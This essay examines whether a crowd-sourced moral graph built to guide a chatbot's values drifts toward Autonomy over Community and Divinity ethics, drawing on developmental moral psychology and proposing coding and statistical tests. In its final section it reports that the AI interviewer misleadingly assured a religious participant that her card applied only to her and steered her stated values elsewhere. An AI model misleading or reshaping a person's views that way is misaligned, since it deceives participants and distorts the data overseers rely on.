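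Emler and his colleagues recruited students who identified as left-wing, moderate or right-wing. The students answered the test once as themselves and once as they thought someone with a different political outlook would. Moderate and right-wing students scored higher when they answered as a radical. This is a problem for a test of development, because a student who had not yet reached postconventional reasoning shouldn't be able to produce it by imitating a radical. The researchers concluded that "moral reasoning and political attitudes are by and large one and the same thing", at least among adults. A later study of 75 politically active students and graduates in another political culture also supported this interpretation.

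A defender could answer that the students had to understand the high-scoring considerations to pick them out, so the right-wing students had already developed this ability and simply preferred other reasons. But if two people understand the same arguments and one prefers law and order, the difference in their scores reflects what they value. Showing that the higher scorer is more mature requires a further argument.

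Narvaez and colleagues deny that the test measures only ideology. They cite more than 400 publications, including studies that followed people over time, distinguished experts from novices, or raised scores through moral education. They also accept that the overlap with politics is substantial. A review by their group found 37 significant associations with liberal attitudes, usually correlations between 0.40 and 0.60. They explain this overlap by saying that people who learn to hold authorities accountable tend to find liberal positions more appealing.

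To separate the two, they studied 96 members of two churches in the same Minnesota neighborhood, one liberal and one conservative. They measured religious ideology, political identity and moral judgment, and used all three to predict opinions on issues such as free speech and abortion. Together the measures predicted these opinions very well (a multiple correlation of 0.79), and better than any one did alone. But this doesn't settle the question, because adding the Defining Issues Test would also improve the prediction if it were just another imperfect measure of liberal outlook. Combining several such measures reduces error. The studies that follow people over time are more persuasive evidence of development, although education, which goes along with rising scores, might also change people's politics.

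Narvaez and colleagues also loosened Kohlberg's definition of postconventional reasoning to cover appeals to ideals that people can share and that are open to public debate. They explicitly include communitarian philosophers such as Michael Sandel, who criticize liberal individualism. By this standard, a person could grow morally while keeping the same ethic. For example, a man might care for his aging father because custom demands it, then come to think that families owe care to those who raised them, a view he can defend to someone with different customs. He would have moved from one Community value to another. Under the revised theory, a drift toward Autonomy is not automatically growth, because growth depends on the quality of the reasons rather than their subject.

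### A different curve for each ethic

In *Through two lenses*, Jensen (2008) set out her alternative, the cultural-developmental template. It charts how much people use each of the three ethics across their lives, with one line for each ethic, and the lines can vary between cultures. Only the slopes of the lines are meaningful, so their heights can't be compared with each other.

The Autonomy line starts early and stays roughly level. Small children everywhere talk about getting hurt and getting what they want, and they notice when others are hurt. Older children and adults add rights and fairness, so the kinds of reasons change more than their number. The Community line climbs from childhood into adulthood, as people think first about their families, then friends and school, and eventually workplaces and society as a whole. The Divinity line is often low in childhood and rises in adolescence.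 Jensen explains that an all-knowing God beyond the world is an abstract idea, which teenagers can apply to moral questions more easily than seven-year-olds can. Many religions also give young people moral responsibility at about this age, through ceremonies such as confirmation or bar mitzvah.

These are only starting points. Where children see adults bathe, dress and feed the gods, as in many Hindu homes, sacred reasons are concrete and may appear early. Where religion asks people to renounce self-interest, Autonomy may fall with age. Jensen (2018) later wrote in *The cultural-developmental approach to moral psychology* that culture affects whether an ethic emerges, when it emerges and how steeply it changes.

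A theory this adjustable could fit any result. Jensen guards against this by predicting the curves from what researchers already know about a community's adults before examining its children. These predictions can fail, as one did in her most detailed American test.

### 120 Presbyterians

Jensen and McKenzie (2016), in *The Moral Reasoning of U.S. Evangelical and Mainline Protestant Children*, compared two Presbyterian churches in a large East Coast metropolitan area. One was evangelical and strongly committed to scripture as an authority. The other was mainline, part of the older and generally more liberal branch of American Protestantism. The participants from each church were 20 children aged 7 to 12, 20 adolescents aged 13 to 18 and 20 adults aged 36 to 57.

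Interviewers talked to almost all of them at home, for about an hour with the children and an hour and a half with the adults. They asked about five public issues: giving money to panhandlers, physically disciplining children, divorce, interracial marriage and capital punishment. They also asked each person to describe a personal moral experience. The transcripts contained 1,817 moral reasons, which the researchers sorted by ethic.

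Averaged over both churches, Autonomy reasons fell from 1.34 per issue among children to 1.27 among adolescents and 0.95 among adults. Community reasons rose from 0.56 among children to 1.05 among adolescents. Divinity reasons rose from 0.49 among adolescents to 0.67 among adults, but they differed much more between the churches, with 0.78 per issue among evangelicals and 0.13 among mainline members.

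The next table gives the average number of reasons per public issue in each group. The last column shows Autonomy as a percentage of the three figures' total.

| Group | Autonomy | Community | Divinity | Autonomy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical children | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 56% |
| Evangelical adolescents | 1.02 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 33% |
| Evangelical adults | 0.68 | 1.50 | 1.19 | 20% |
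| Mainline children | 1.49 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 70% |
| Mainline adolescents | 1.49 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 58% |
| Mainline adults | 1.21 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 53% |

Jensen and McKenzie found a significant fall in Autonomy between childhood and adolescence, although the averages, 1.34 and 1.27, are close. The shares help to explain this. Adolescents gave about 16.5 reasons in a whole interview, compared with 12.6 for children, and the analysis took this difference into account. Autonomy's share fell because adolescents gave roughly the same number of Autonomy reasons as children but many more Community reasons and, in the evangelical church, many more Divinity reasons.

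Jensen and McKenzie predicted that Autonomy would decline with age among evangelicals and hold steady among mainline members. It fell with age overall, contradicting the prediction for mainline members, and the statistical test found no difference between the churches in how it fell. But the evangelical decline looks steeper in the table, and with only 20 people in each group the study could easily have missed a real difference, so the result doesn't show that both churches follow the same curve.

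The kinds of Autonomy reasons changed too. Reasons about people's well-being and interests, combined with those about rewards and punishments, fell from 0.86 among children to 0.69 among adolescents and 0.52 among adults. A mainline child thought that panhandlers should get food and water so that they would live longer, but no adult group often gave reasons about someone else's physical health. Reasons about rights and fairness rose from 0.33 among children to 0.43 among adolescents, then fell to 0.26 among adults. Under Kohlberg's theory, these reasons should matter most to the oldest group. However, a count of reasons doesn't measure their quality, and an adult who appeals to rights once may do so with more understanding than a teenager who appeals to them twice.

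The churches also differed in where their members used Divinity reasons. Evangelical adolescents and adults used them more for public issues than for their own experiences. Mainline adults did the opposite, with 0.38 Divinity reasons for private experiences and 0.20 for public issues.

The study's main weakness is that it compared people of different ages at one time. Jensen and McKenzie finished collecting their data in 2004, so the adults were born roughly between the mid-1940s and the late 1960s, and the adolescents in the 1980s and early 1990s. The adults may have used less Autonomy because they were older, or because they grew up in a less individualistic America and had always reasoned that way. The researchers think the children and adolescents probably belong to the same generation, so the rise in Community between those groups is easier to attribute to age than the later fall in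 Autonomy.

If most arrows in a moral graph ran from Community to Autonomy, they would point the opposite way from the change with age in both churches. The contrast would be stark for evangelicals, whose Autonomy share drops with age from over half to a fifth. It would be milder for mainline members, whose mix of reasons changed little after adolescence and who still gave more Autonomy reasons than any other kind as adults. A crowd of secular or mildly religious Americans might resemble the mainline church, in which case the arrows would run against a fairly small change with age.

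### Twenties, temples and Thai parents

Jensen and McKenzie interviewed nobody between 19 and 35, although the template predicts a temporary rise in Autonomy among people in their twenties in cultures that give them a long time to explore work, love and beliefs before settling down. They cite two studies of Americans of this age that fit the prediction, but confirming that the rise is temporary would require following the same people into their thirties and forties.

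If the emphasis on Autonomy is a temporary phase, the age of the people who endorse an arrow matters. A 24-year-old may sincerely think that moving from duty to self-discovery makes a person wiser, and may disagree at 45. The moral graph trial balanced its sample by age, so its arrows shouldn't come mainly from people in their twenties. Splitting the endorsements by age would still help. If participants over 40 approved the same moves toward Autonomy as those under 30, this phase could not explain the drift.

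Recent studies outside the United States support parts of the template and make any general claim about reversal harder to defend. *Moral reasoning among children in India* found that older children used Community more than younger ones, drawing on Indian ideas about duty. Younger children already used Divinity, as the template predicts for a place where religion is part of daily routine. The children's Autonomy reasons also differed by social status. High-status children talked about independent individuals and their psychology, while low-status children often talked about fear of physical punishment. A child who moved from a reason about being beaten to one about family duty would be moving away from Autonomy, but few people would consider that a loss.

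Pandya and Bhangaokar (2024), in *The development of moral reasoning in urban, high‐social class families from Gujarat*, used a better design because they followed the same people over time. They interviewed 72 children in the Indian city of Vadodara twice, about four and a half years apart. The younger group went from about 8 to 13 years old and the older group from about 11 and a half to nearly 16. Community rose between middle childhood and adolescence, as it had among the Presbyterians, but Autonomy rose too. Divinity was prominent in middle childhood and fell significantly by early adolescence.

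For these children, a move from Divinity toward Autonomy would fit the usual change with age. The religious reasons they were leaving behind were mostly about avoiding punishment from God, which made up much of the younger children's moral reasoning. By adolescence, appeals to the authority of God and custom had become more prominent. A count by ethic shows a decline in Divinity, but a believer might see a child outgrowing fear and beginning to understand obedience. The children came from urban families of high social class and were no older than 16, so the study can't settle how Indian adults reason.

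In *The globalization and localization of moral values*, McKenzie and Jensen (2024) gave a questionnaire on the three ethics to 40 adolescents and 40 parents in Thailand, half of them in a rural community and half in a globalized northern city. The urban adolescents were the most likely to put Autonomy first and the least likely to put Community first. Their parents valued Community more than they did. The template would predict this difference from age, but it could also appear if globalization had permanently changed the younger generation. The urban parents also valued Community more than rural parents did, so exposure to a global city doesn't simply weaken duty. Perhaps some parents hold on to it more firmly when they see their children losing it.

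These studies support a rise in Community reasoning from childhood to adolescence quite well, since it appears in American churches and among Indian children, including some followed over time. The fall in Autonomy is much less secure, because the Presbyterian study's evidence for it comes from comparing generations and the longitudinal study in Vadodara found the opposite. An upgrade that abandons Community for Autonomy therefore runs against a fairly common pattern in growing up, and the evidence for calling it a reversal is stronger than the evidence that people normally move away from Autonomy.

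### Older and wiser

None of this would show that a crowd drifting toward Autonomy was making a mistake, because the way people's values usually change with age doesn't settle which values are better. Hearing also changes predictably with age, and it gets worse. Kohlberg knew that he needed more than a sequence of stages to show that the later ones were better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* recounts that he promised, in the title of his first monograph on ethics, to commit the naturalistic fallacy and get away with it, the fallacy being to infer that something is good because it is natural. He argued on philosophical grounds that the later stages resolve conflicts more justly, by a standard that anyone could accept whichever side they were on. Philosophers objected that this standard came from the Kantian tradition, and that psychological research could hardly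 have proved rival traditions wrong.

The template needs an argument of this sort even more, because Jensen describes how people change without ranking the results. Adults might use more Community reasons because they have learned something, and they might also use more because they have more roles. A woman of 45 with two children, an employer and a sick mother has more duties to mention than she had at 15, even if her view of duty has never changed.

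Jensen and McKenzie emphasize another cause, that culture shapes moral reasoning more as people get older. Their researchers saw a Bible in nearly every evangelical home and few religious objects in the mainline ones. By about age 10, children in the two churches already reasoned somewhat differently, and the adults differed more. If people move closer to their own community's outlook as they age, older evangelicals and older mainline Protestants can't both be approaching wisdom unless wisdom takes different forms in different communities. The same worry applies to Kohlberg's stages, because the highest ones are most common among people whose schooling and city life encourage them.

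Klingefjord and colleagues hold that a gain in wisdom depends on the person's own judgment, which age trends don't record. A long-running study could come closer to measuring it by asking people at 45 to read the interviews they gave at 15 and say which outlook they prefer. Most would probably choose their current one, but a 15-year-old who could read the later interview might be just as sure that the change was for the worse.

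## Coding upgrades by ethic and measuring their direction

To measure the direction of a moral graph, an analyst has to sort its cards by ethic and then calculate a number from the results. Psychologists have good tools for the sorting, but they built them for interviews and questionnaires rather than cards of three or four lines. The number is simple to calculate but easy to misread, because a graph can lean heavily toward Autonomy even when the people who voted on it had no preference for that ethic.

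### The coding manual and the questionnaires

In *Moral Development in a Global World*, a 2015 collection of studies, Jensen published four instruments for research on the three ethics. Of the four, her coding manual suits values cards best because it sorts reasons that people gave in their own words. It divides the ethics into 44 types of reason, each with a definition and examples.

| Ethic | Types | Some of the types | Virtues that fall under it |
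|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 15 | Rights; fairness; the well-being of oneself or another person; conscience | Self-expression, independence |
| Community | 13 | Duty to others; social order; an important person's authority | Self-moderation, loyalty |
| Divinity | 16 | God's authority; scriptural authority; God-given conscience | Awe, faithfulness, humility |

Coders give every reason an ethic and a type. Jensen and McKenzie explain that having to name a type keeps coders from skipping reasons and shows them whether a speaker said enough for the ethic to be clear. Their interviews with 120 Presbyterians filled 3,840 pages of transcript. Two coders worked independently on a random fifth of the interviews and agreed well on the ethic (kappa = 0.84). They chose the same type 80% of the time and settled their differences by discussion.

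Coders of values cards would probably agree less than coders of Jensen and McKenzie's interviews. A participant who called something harmful had to say what kind of harm it was and who suffered it, because the interviewers could ask follow-up questions, which is impossible with a card. The interview sample also included an evangelical church, which supplied plenty of Divinity reasons. When almost every reason belongs to one ethic, coders can agree often but barely more than they would by chance. If two coders each put 90% of the lines under Autonomy and the rest under Community, they would agree on 82% of the lines by chance. Actual agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only 0.17. An analyst should therefore report agreement for each ethic separately.

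The questionnaires measure people instead of texts. *Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale items and coding, English version, 2011* (Guerra and Giner-Sorolla, 2011) lists the items of a scale known as CADS. Participants read 22 endings to the phrase "An action/behaviour is right if…" and 22 to a matching phrase about wrong actions, and rate each from 1 (never) to 7 (always). In an earlier version, participants rated how important each standard was to their judgment, but some found that hard to understand. Ten items measure Autonomy, 16 Community and 18 Divinity, so researchers have to compare averages rather than totals.

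CADS covers a narrower range of reasons than the manual. Its Autonomy items are about choice, privacy, self-defense and a person's rights and needs, and none mentions fairness. Most of its Community items are about whether society or the family accepts an act, so they measure deference to a group's opinion at least as much as duty. A woman who nurses her mother out of duty, while her relatives think she is wasting her life, might get a low Community score.

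A shorter questionnaire, the Ethical Values Assessment (EVA), has 18 items in its full form and 12 in its short form (Nicoara, Nicoară and Popescu, 2023, *Psychometric Properties of Romanian Version of the Ethical Values Assessment Questionnaire*). Padilla-Walker and Jensen (2016), in *Validation of the long- and short-form of the Ethical Values Assessment (EVA)*, found that answers to the short form fell acceptably into three groups matching the three ethics. They could establish that the items work the same way at different ages for only some of the subscales and age groups. A gap in EVA scores between voters aged 25 and 60 might therefore come partly from differences in how they understood the items.

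Either questionnaire would be worth giving to the people who judge the stories, although neither can code a card. If only participants who already score high on Autonomy approve moves toward it, the arrows mostly reflect what those voters already believed. Approval from people who score high on Community or Divinity would be harder to explain by their prior beliefs.

### Coding a card line by line

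The 85 cards in the American graph have about four lines each, perhaps 340 in all, so two people could code every line independently. Before they start, someone else should remove the titles, summaries, arrows, votes and rankings, and shuffle the cards.

For each line, a coder asks what good it ultimately serves. Shweder's foreword to Jensen's collection describes moral justification as a chain of reasons that ends in a "terminal good", which needs no further reason. For a line about finding a mentor, the chain could end in the respect that young people owe their elders, which is a Community reason, or in helping the person make a clearer choice of their own, which is an Autonomy reason. If the line doesn't show where the chain ends, the coder should mark it as unclear rather than guess.

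A card's shares are the proportions of its clear lines that fall under each ethic. Suppose a card about caring for an aging father has four clear lines: what he is afraid of, what a daughter owes him, what the family has always done for its old people, and moments when nursing him feels like prayer. The father's fear falls under Autonomy because it concerns another individual's well-being. The daughter's duty and the family custom fall under Community, and the prayer falls under Divinity. The shares are therefore 0.25 for Autonomy, 0.50 for Community and 0.25 for Divinity.

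Coders must not know which cards the crowd judged wiser, because their expectations could affect how they read ambiguous lines. Someone who knows that discipline lost to curiosity, and who expects the crowd to favor Autonomy, will be tempted to interpret discipline as obedience. Removing the arrows won't help if a coder has read about the project and remembers this example, so the coders should be people who haven't read about it. Coders' backgrounds can also affect their interpretations. A secular coder may take "conscience" to mean private judgment, where a Catholic would think of something God put in us. A team that includes both is more likely to notice that the word is ambiguous.

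Matching the words on a card to the manual's lists would miscode some cards, although it would be quicker. The manual lists humility as a Divinity virtue, but on "Epistemic Humility", a sample card from Klingefjord and colleagues, the word means admitting the limits of one's understanding. Other lines on the card concern doubts about one's methods and the difference between fact and speculation. These are standards for thinking well, and they may not belong to any of the three ethics. A graph about how a chatbot should give advice could contain many such cards, so an analyst ought to publish the proportion of lines that coders could not place before any other figure.

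Some lines will contain more than one reason. Shweder's foreword gives the example of Amish communities that let young people see the outside world before they decide on baptism. Most come back, combining a free choice with commitment to a community and to God. Under Jensen's manual, each reason gets a single ethic, so a coder would have to split a line like this into separate reasons and count each one.

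### The published upgrades

Klingefjord et al. and the Meaning Alignment Institute describe a few upgrades in enough detail to try the method on them. The codings below are constructed for illustration, and trained coders might well reject some of them.

**Discipline to curiosity.** The discipline card has four lines: examples of discipline that can inspire the user, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined actions. The last line is an Autonomy reason because it concerns how a person feels about their own accomplishments. The purpose of discipline is unclear in the other three. If discipline means self-moderation, they fall under Community, and the card's shares are 0.25 Autonomy, 0.75 Community and 0 Divinity. If it is a means to personal achievement, the whole card falls under Autonomy.

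The curiosity card lists moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user toward their passions. All three lines seem to fit Autonomy, so the arrow between the cards represents either a move of 0.75 toward Autonomy or no move.

The surrounding material supports both interpretations. The parent in the scenario wants to make a boy "behave properly", which sounds like Community. But in GPT-4's working notes for the transition story, the underlying reason for discipline is achievement and personal growth. Participants then read a story whose narrator had wanted to succeed all along and found a more enjoyable way to do it. They never judged whether a child should give up obedience for curiosity.

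In the abortion scenario, participants agreed that it is better to help a confused person engage with her confusion than to help her follow her intuition. Both values are about how a person can reach a good decision of her own, so this upgrade probably stays within Autonomy.

**Mentors to critical thinking.** The Meaning Alignment Institute describes a chain of three values, starting with the bulleted list of viewpoints that ChatGPT often gives in response to a hard question. Participants thought it was better to help people find mentors or explore the options with ChatGPT, and better still to help them think critically about the viewpoints and apply their own critiques.

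Critical thinking of this kind belongs to Autonomy, if it belongs to any of the ethics, but mentors are harder to code. Klingefjord and colleagues quote participants on finding people with more wisdom and life experience, and on seeing one's life through the eyes of someone older. They present these lines as a more precise account of what people who value "Authority" and "Tradition" might want. This suggests coding mentors as Community, which would make the arrow from mentors to critical thinking a clear move toward Autonomy. However, the participants also say in these lines that older people can help the girl get perspective, which makes them advisers to her own decision. On that interpretation, both ends of the arrow belong to Autonomy.

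**Religious adherence to faith-anchored growth.** The participant behind "Religious Adherence" appealed to a commandment and to the Bible, which are Divinity reasons. The card is less definite, with lines about situations where the user's religious beliefs guide decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that align with the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them. A coder could interpret these lines as respect for whatever the user believes, which would be an Autonomy reason. The interviewer offered the participant that interpretation, but she rejected it because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. Coding the lines as Divinity is much closer to her view.

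The winning value in this branch of the graph is "Faith-anchored personal growth". According to Klingefjord and colleagues, it means ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their personal conscience. Since it won a whole branch, the path to it may run through other cards. How the value is coded depends on where the conscience comes from, because Jensen's manual lists plain "conscience" under Autonomy and "God-given conscience" under Divinity. If the conscience is God-given, the whole move stays within Divinity. If it is the person's own, half of the winning value may belong to Autonomy, and a coder who also gives weight to the word "personal" in the other half could code the whole value as Autonomy.

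Even if both values belong to Divinity, the believer now consults her conscience as well as the teachings of her religion. Piaget would have called this a step toward autonomy, in his sense of judging for oneself, though the reasons are still about God. Counting by ethic would not record this change. To catch such moves, an analyst could also compare types within an ethic, for example by counting how often scriptural authority gives way to God-given conscience.

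The table shows how far the result for these four upgrades depends on the coder.

| Upgrade | Change in Autonomy share, cautious coding | Change in Autonomy share, coding most favorable to a drift |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline to curiosity | 0 | +0.75 |
| Intuition to engaging with confusion | 0 | 0 |
| Mentors to critical thinking | 0 | +1 |
| Religious adherence to faith-anchored growth | 0 | +1 |
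| Average | 0 | +0.69 |

The choice of examples matters just as much. The table leaves out the earlier step in the mentor chain, from a bulleted list to mentors. If a list of viewpoints counts as Autonomy because it leaves the choice to the reader, and mentors count as Community, that step moves the full distance away from Autonomy. Adding it cuts the average in the last column from 0.69 to 0.35. Klingefjord and colleagues mention another arrow, from bulleted viewpoints to helping users articulate their own understanding, which would stay within Autonomy and lower the average further.

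So these examples can't establish a drift, even under the most favorable coding. The graph has 100 arrows, and its makers picked a few to show that people who disagree about abortion can agree about values. They had no reason to pick a representative set, and a vivid change, such as from discipline to curiosity, makes a better illustration than a slight adjustment between two similar cards.

### The measure

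Once every card has its shares, the rest is subtraction. Call a card's shares a, c and d, for Autonomy, Community and Divinity, so that a + c + d = 1. For an arrow from card 1 to the wiser card 2:

change = (a₂ − a₁, c₂ − c₁, d₂ − d₁)

drift = the sum of the changes along all the arrows, divided by the number of arrows

Suppose an arrow runs from the constructed card about the aging father, with shares of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, to another constructed card with shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The change is +0.50 for Autonomy, −0.25 for Community and −0.25 for Divinity. The three changes always add up to zero, as do the three drift figures. A drift of +1 in Autonomy would mean that every arrow ran from a card with no Autonomy to one with only Autonomy.

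Because shares must add up to 1, an ethic's share can fall even when a card keeps every line about it. For example, if a card has two lines about family duty, and a wiser card keeps both and adds two about what each member of the family needs, the Community share falls from 1 to 0.5. This could happen often, since Klingefjord and colleagues count a value as wiser if it balances the old one against other things that matter. Publishing the number of lines under each ethic along with the shares would show when it does. If moves toward Autonomy mostly add lines, the crowd is widening its values, and a traditional believer has less reason to object than if the duties disappear.

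A small average can also hide a very one-sided pattern. In a constructed graph of 100 arrows, 85 connect one Autonomy card to another, 15 run from Community or Divinity to Autonomy, and none runs the other way. The drift is only +0.15, even though the crowd chose Autonomy every time it moved between ethics. Conversely, an average can suggest a pattern when there is little evidence for one. In a graph of 20 arrows, three extreme arrows pointing the same way could produce the same drift. A table counting the arrows from each ethic to each of the others would prevent both mistakes.

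Only arrows that cross between ethics bear on the question, and there may not be many. If 20 arrows crossed between Autonomy and the other two ethics, and each was equally likely to point either way, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 11% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 15 to 5 about 4% of the time. So even a large imbalance in a graph of this size could be luck. This calculation also overstates the evidence by treating each arrow as a separate piece of it.

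### Proposal and endorsement

If the arrows in the finished graph tend to point toward Autonomy, that doesn't show that voters favored it, because voters only judge the transitions that the system shows them.

In a constructed example, a model proposes 100 transitions, 80 toward Autonomy and 20 away from it, and participants accept 70% of each kind. The graph then has 56 arrows toward Autonomy and 14 away. This four-to-one ratio comes from the model's proposals and is not evidence of a preference for Autonomy among participants, who accept both kinds at the same rate.

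The next table compares this graph with a second constructed graph, which has balanced proposals but unbalanced voters. For simplicity, every arrow spans the full distance between Autonomy and another ethic.

| | Lopsided proposals | Lopsided voters |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed toward / away from Autonomy | 80 / 20 | 50 / 50 |
| Accepted toward / away | 70% / 70% | 80% / 40% |
| Arrows toward / away | 56 / 14 | 40 / 20 |
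| Drift in Autonomy | +0.60 | +0.33 |

The voters who preferred Autonomy produced the graph with the smaller drift, so judging only by the finished arrows would lead to the wrong conclusion about both crowds. The fair test compares participants' approval rate for stories that move toward Autonomy with their approval rate for stories that move away from it. This requires a record of every story participants saw, including those they rejected.

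Even this comparison may reveal little about the American trial. The Meaning Alignment Institute dropped only 2 of its 71 candidate arrows because voters disagreed about the direction, and Klingefjord and colleagues report leaving a conflict unresolved about 4% of the time. If hardly any candidates failed for other reasons, acceptance rates would be close to 100% in both directions, and the direction of the graph would depend almost entirely on the direction of the proposals.

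Individual votes carry more information than the finished graph, because two stories may both win a majority, one with 90% of participants saying yes and the other with 60%. An analyst can compare the average share of yes votes for stories that move toward Autonomy with the average for stories that move away. If the averages are close, the votes give little sign that participants favored either direction, even if most upgrades in the finished graph move the same way.

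The comparison would still be rough, because different people judged different stories. The system showed participants stories close to their own cards, so those who judged a move away from scripture were probably more religious than those who judged a move between two ways of exploring options. The stories also differ in quality, so participants might reject a return to duty only because its story was dull.

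A better design would show each transition in both directions. For every pair of cards, the model writes one story in which a person moves from the first card to the second and another in which a person moves from the second to the first. Each participant sees only one story, chosen at random, since someone who had read both would feel pressure to be consistent. The crowd's preference for a pair is the share of yes votes for one direction minus the share for the other.

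A reversed version of the astronomy story might have a narrator who chases every new interest and finishes nothing. She joins a choir where 20 people depend on her to know her part, and after a winter of dutiful practice she hears things in the music that she had never been curious enough to find. If 80% of participants thought the astronomy lover had become wiser and 75% thought the same of the singer, they would mainly be responding to a well-told story of growth. If only 20% thought so of the singer, they would be preferring curiosity to discipline.

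The institute describes the two arrows it dropped as "bidirectional", so its data may already include a few pairs that participants judged both ways. A full test would need a new trial, but not an especially large one. If 500 participants judged three stories each, they would cast 1,500 votes, or 15 per story for 50 pairs in two directions. That is too few to assess any single pair, because the margin of error on the preference would be about 36 percentage points. With all the pairs pooled, the smallest detectable overall preference would be 5 or 6 points, or somewhat more after accounting for each person voting three times.

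Reversal doesn't remove every source of bias. If the model writes more convincing stories about people who find freedom than about people who find duty, that difference will still look like a preference for freedom. Independent readers could rate how well written each story is, or people who made the change in each direction could supply the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest using real transitions from users' conversations instead of generated ones.

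### Rankings and shared evidence

One training method that Klingefjord and colleagues propose takes the highest-ranked card for each context and rates the model's answers against it. A model trained this way would learn from the arrows only indirectly, through the PageRank list, so the top of that list matters more than the typical arrow. A slight drift in the arrows' direction can determine which cards rank highest.

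In a constructed graph of six cards, five belong to Community and one to Autonomy. The crowd judges one Community card wiser than each of the other four, and the Autonomy card wiser than that one. Four of the five arrows stay within Community, so the drift in Autonomy is only +0.20. With the usual PageRank settings, the Autonomy card gets 36% of the total score and the highest-scoring Community card gets 33%. A model trained on the top-scoring card would follow the Autonomy card every time the context came up.

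Reversing the last arrow changes the drift to −0.20, raises the best Community card to 51%, and lowers the Autonomy card to 10%. This one judgment about one pair of cards changes the winner because the winning card inherits the support of everything below it. An analyst should therefore give three figures for Autonomy: its average share across all the cards, its average weighted by PageRank score, and its share among the winners. In the original graph, these are 17%, 36% and 100%.

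Arrows that share cards also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If one card is the wiser end of 10 arrows out of 100, recoding it from Divinity to Autonomy raises the drift in Autonomy by 0.10. "Faith-anchored personal growth" could be such a card, since it won its branch and its coding is uncertain. A simple check is to remove each card in turn, along with its arrows, and see whether the drift remains.

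Arrows can share voters too. Because each participant judged three related stories, one person's outlook may have influenced several neighboring arrows. To adjust for this overlap, statisticians divide the number of arrows by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of arrows in a cluster and r is how strongly they resemble each other, from 0 to 1. For example, with hypothetical clusters of five and an r of 0.3, the divisor is 2.2, so 100 arrows carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. A more direct method is to draw participants at random from the data, with replacement and with all their votes, rebuild the graph, and repeat this a thousand times or so. The spread in drift across the rebuilt graphs shows how much the drift depends on who happened to take part.

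All the arrows also come from three scenarios, and resampling participants can't correct for that. Jensen and McKenzie cite earlier research in which evangelicals used more Autonomy reasons about abortion than about other public issues, perhaps to appeal to a wider public through the popular language of individualism. The same people might have produced different cards if asked about divorce or capital punishment. The analyst should calculate the drift separately for each scenario. If it appears in the abortion arrows but not the parenting ones, it may reflect how Americans argue about abortion.

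## How the interview, the stories and the adviser's role can set the direction

Even with a wider range of scenarios, any of three parts of the process could tilt the graph toward Autonomy without participants judging autonomy to be wiser. Before anyone votes, a chatbot turns each participant's answers into a card, and GPT-4 writes a story about why one card improves on another. Participants also know that they are helping a chatbot advise a stranger.

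### From "Life is sacred to God" to a card

Klingefjord and colleagues published one interview in full. In their first message about the Christian girl, the participant said that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that the girl would be committing murder. The researchers had a language model score the first answers about abortion for ideology, and this one scored highest. The baby's pain is an Autonomy reason, and the rest of the message appeals mostly to Divinity.

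The interviewer asked for a personal experience, but the participant cited the commandment against killing instead. When asked again, she said that in college she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She had since matured in her faith and changed her mind. The interviewer suggested that part of what she valued was "the process of maturation and reflection", and asked about her feelings. She mentioned fear, worry and how others would feel, then brought the conversation back to the Bible. The interviewer's last question before writing the card was whether consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she said it did.

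The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", is about helping users follow their own religious beliefs, whereas she had been talking about what God forbids. The card omits the commandment, the sacredness of life and the baby's soul.

She noticed the difference and approved the card "as long as the person is a Christian", explaining that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The interviewer assured her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide interactions with all users. This was misleading, because everyone's cards go into a single graph intended to shape one model's behavior. She refused again, then agreed to the card for fellow Christians only. The transcript contains no revised card with that condition.

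When a participant states a rule, the interviewer can ask what good it serves. This is a sensible question for a parent who bans screens after eight, because the parent probably cares about sleep. For someone who obeys because God commands it, the question turns obedience into a means to something else. In Jensen's coding manual, God's authority is a reason in its own right. A believer might answer that obedience brings her closer to God, which is still Divinity, but it is a different reason from the one she started with. (In the published interview, the chatbot never asked what the commandment was for. Its questions about her past and her feelings changed the subject instead.)

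An illustration in the paper suggests that the method treats different rules unequally. Klingefjord and colleagues list values that might lie behind the slogan "Pro-choice", such as encouraging a person to make her own choice and finding actions that affirm her autonomy. These values belong to the same ethic as the slogan. For "Follow the word of the religious leader", they arrive at finding older people who can help her get perspective, which leaves out the leader's authority. The paper also defines a statement as ideological if it aims to justify one social order over another. Many Community reasons openly fit this definition, because defending a hierarchy means defending a social order.

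Klingefjord and colleagues distrust rules because a political campaign can teach people a slogan quickly but can't easily give them a history of making choices by it. That is a good reason to distrust borrowed slogans, but a weaker one for distrusting the rule of a woman who has kept the Sabbath for 30 years, since she has a long history of such choices and attended to the commandment when she made them.

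They also have evidence that participants did not feel converted. They sorted the first answers into three levels of ideology and compared them with a survey question about whether the values people submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Agreement was 89% overall and unrelated to how ideological the first answer had been. This makes it unlikely that the interviewer was attributing values to religious people that they didn't hold. But people have many values, and someone can recognize a card as hers even if it isn't the value she came to express. The woman in the transcript, for example, presumably does value the confidence she gets from the Bible.

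A different interviewer might have led her elsewhere. *From Autonomy to Divinity* is a study of 16 evangelical parents talking with their children, aged six to nine, about stories in which someone fails to help a peer in need. Divinity reasons typically came up together with Autonomy reasons, and the study identifies ways these conversations may encourage children to reason about God. An evangelical parent can thus begin with a hurt child and lead the conversation to what God wants. The chatbot began with that question and moved to a user's beliefs.

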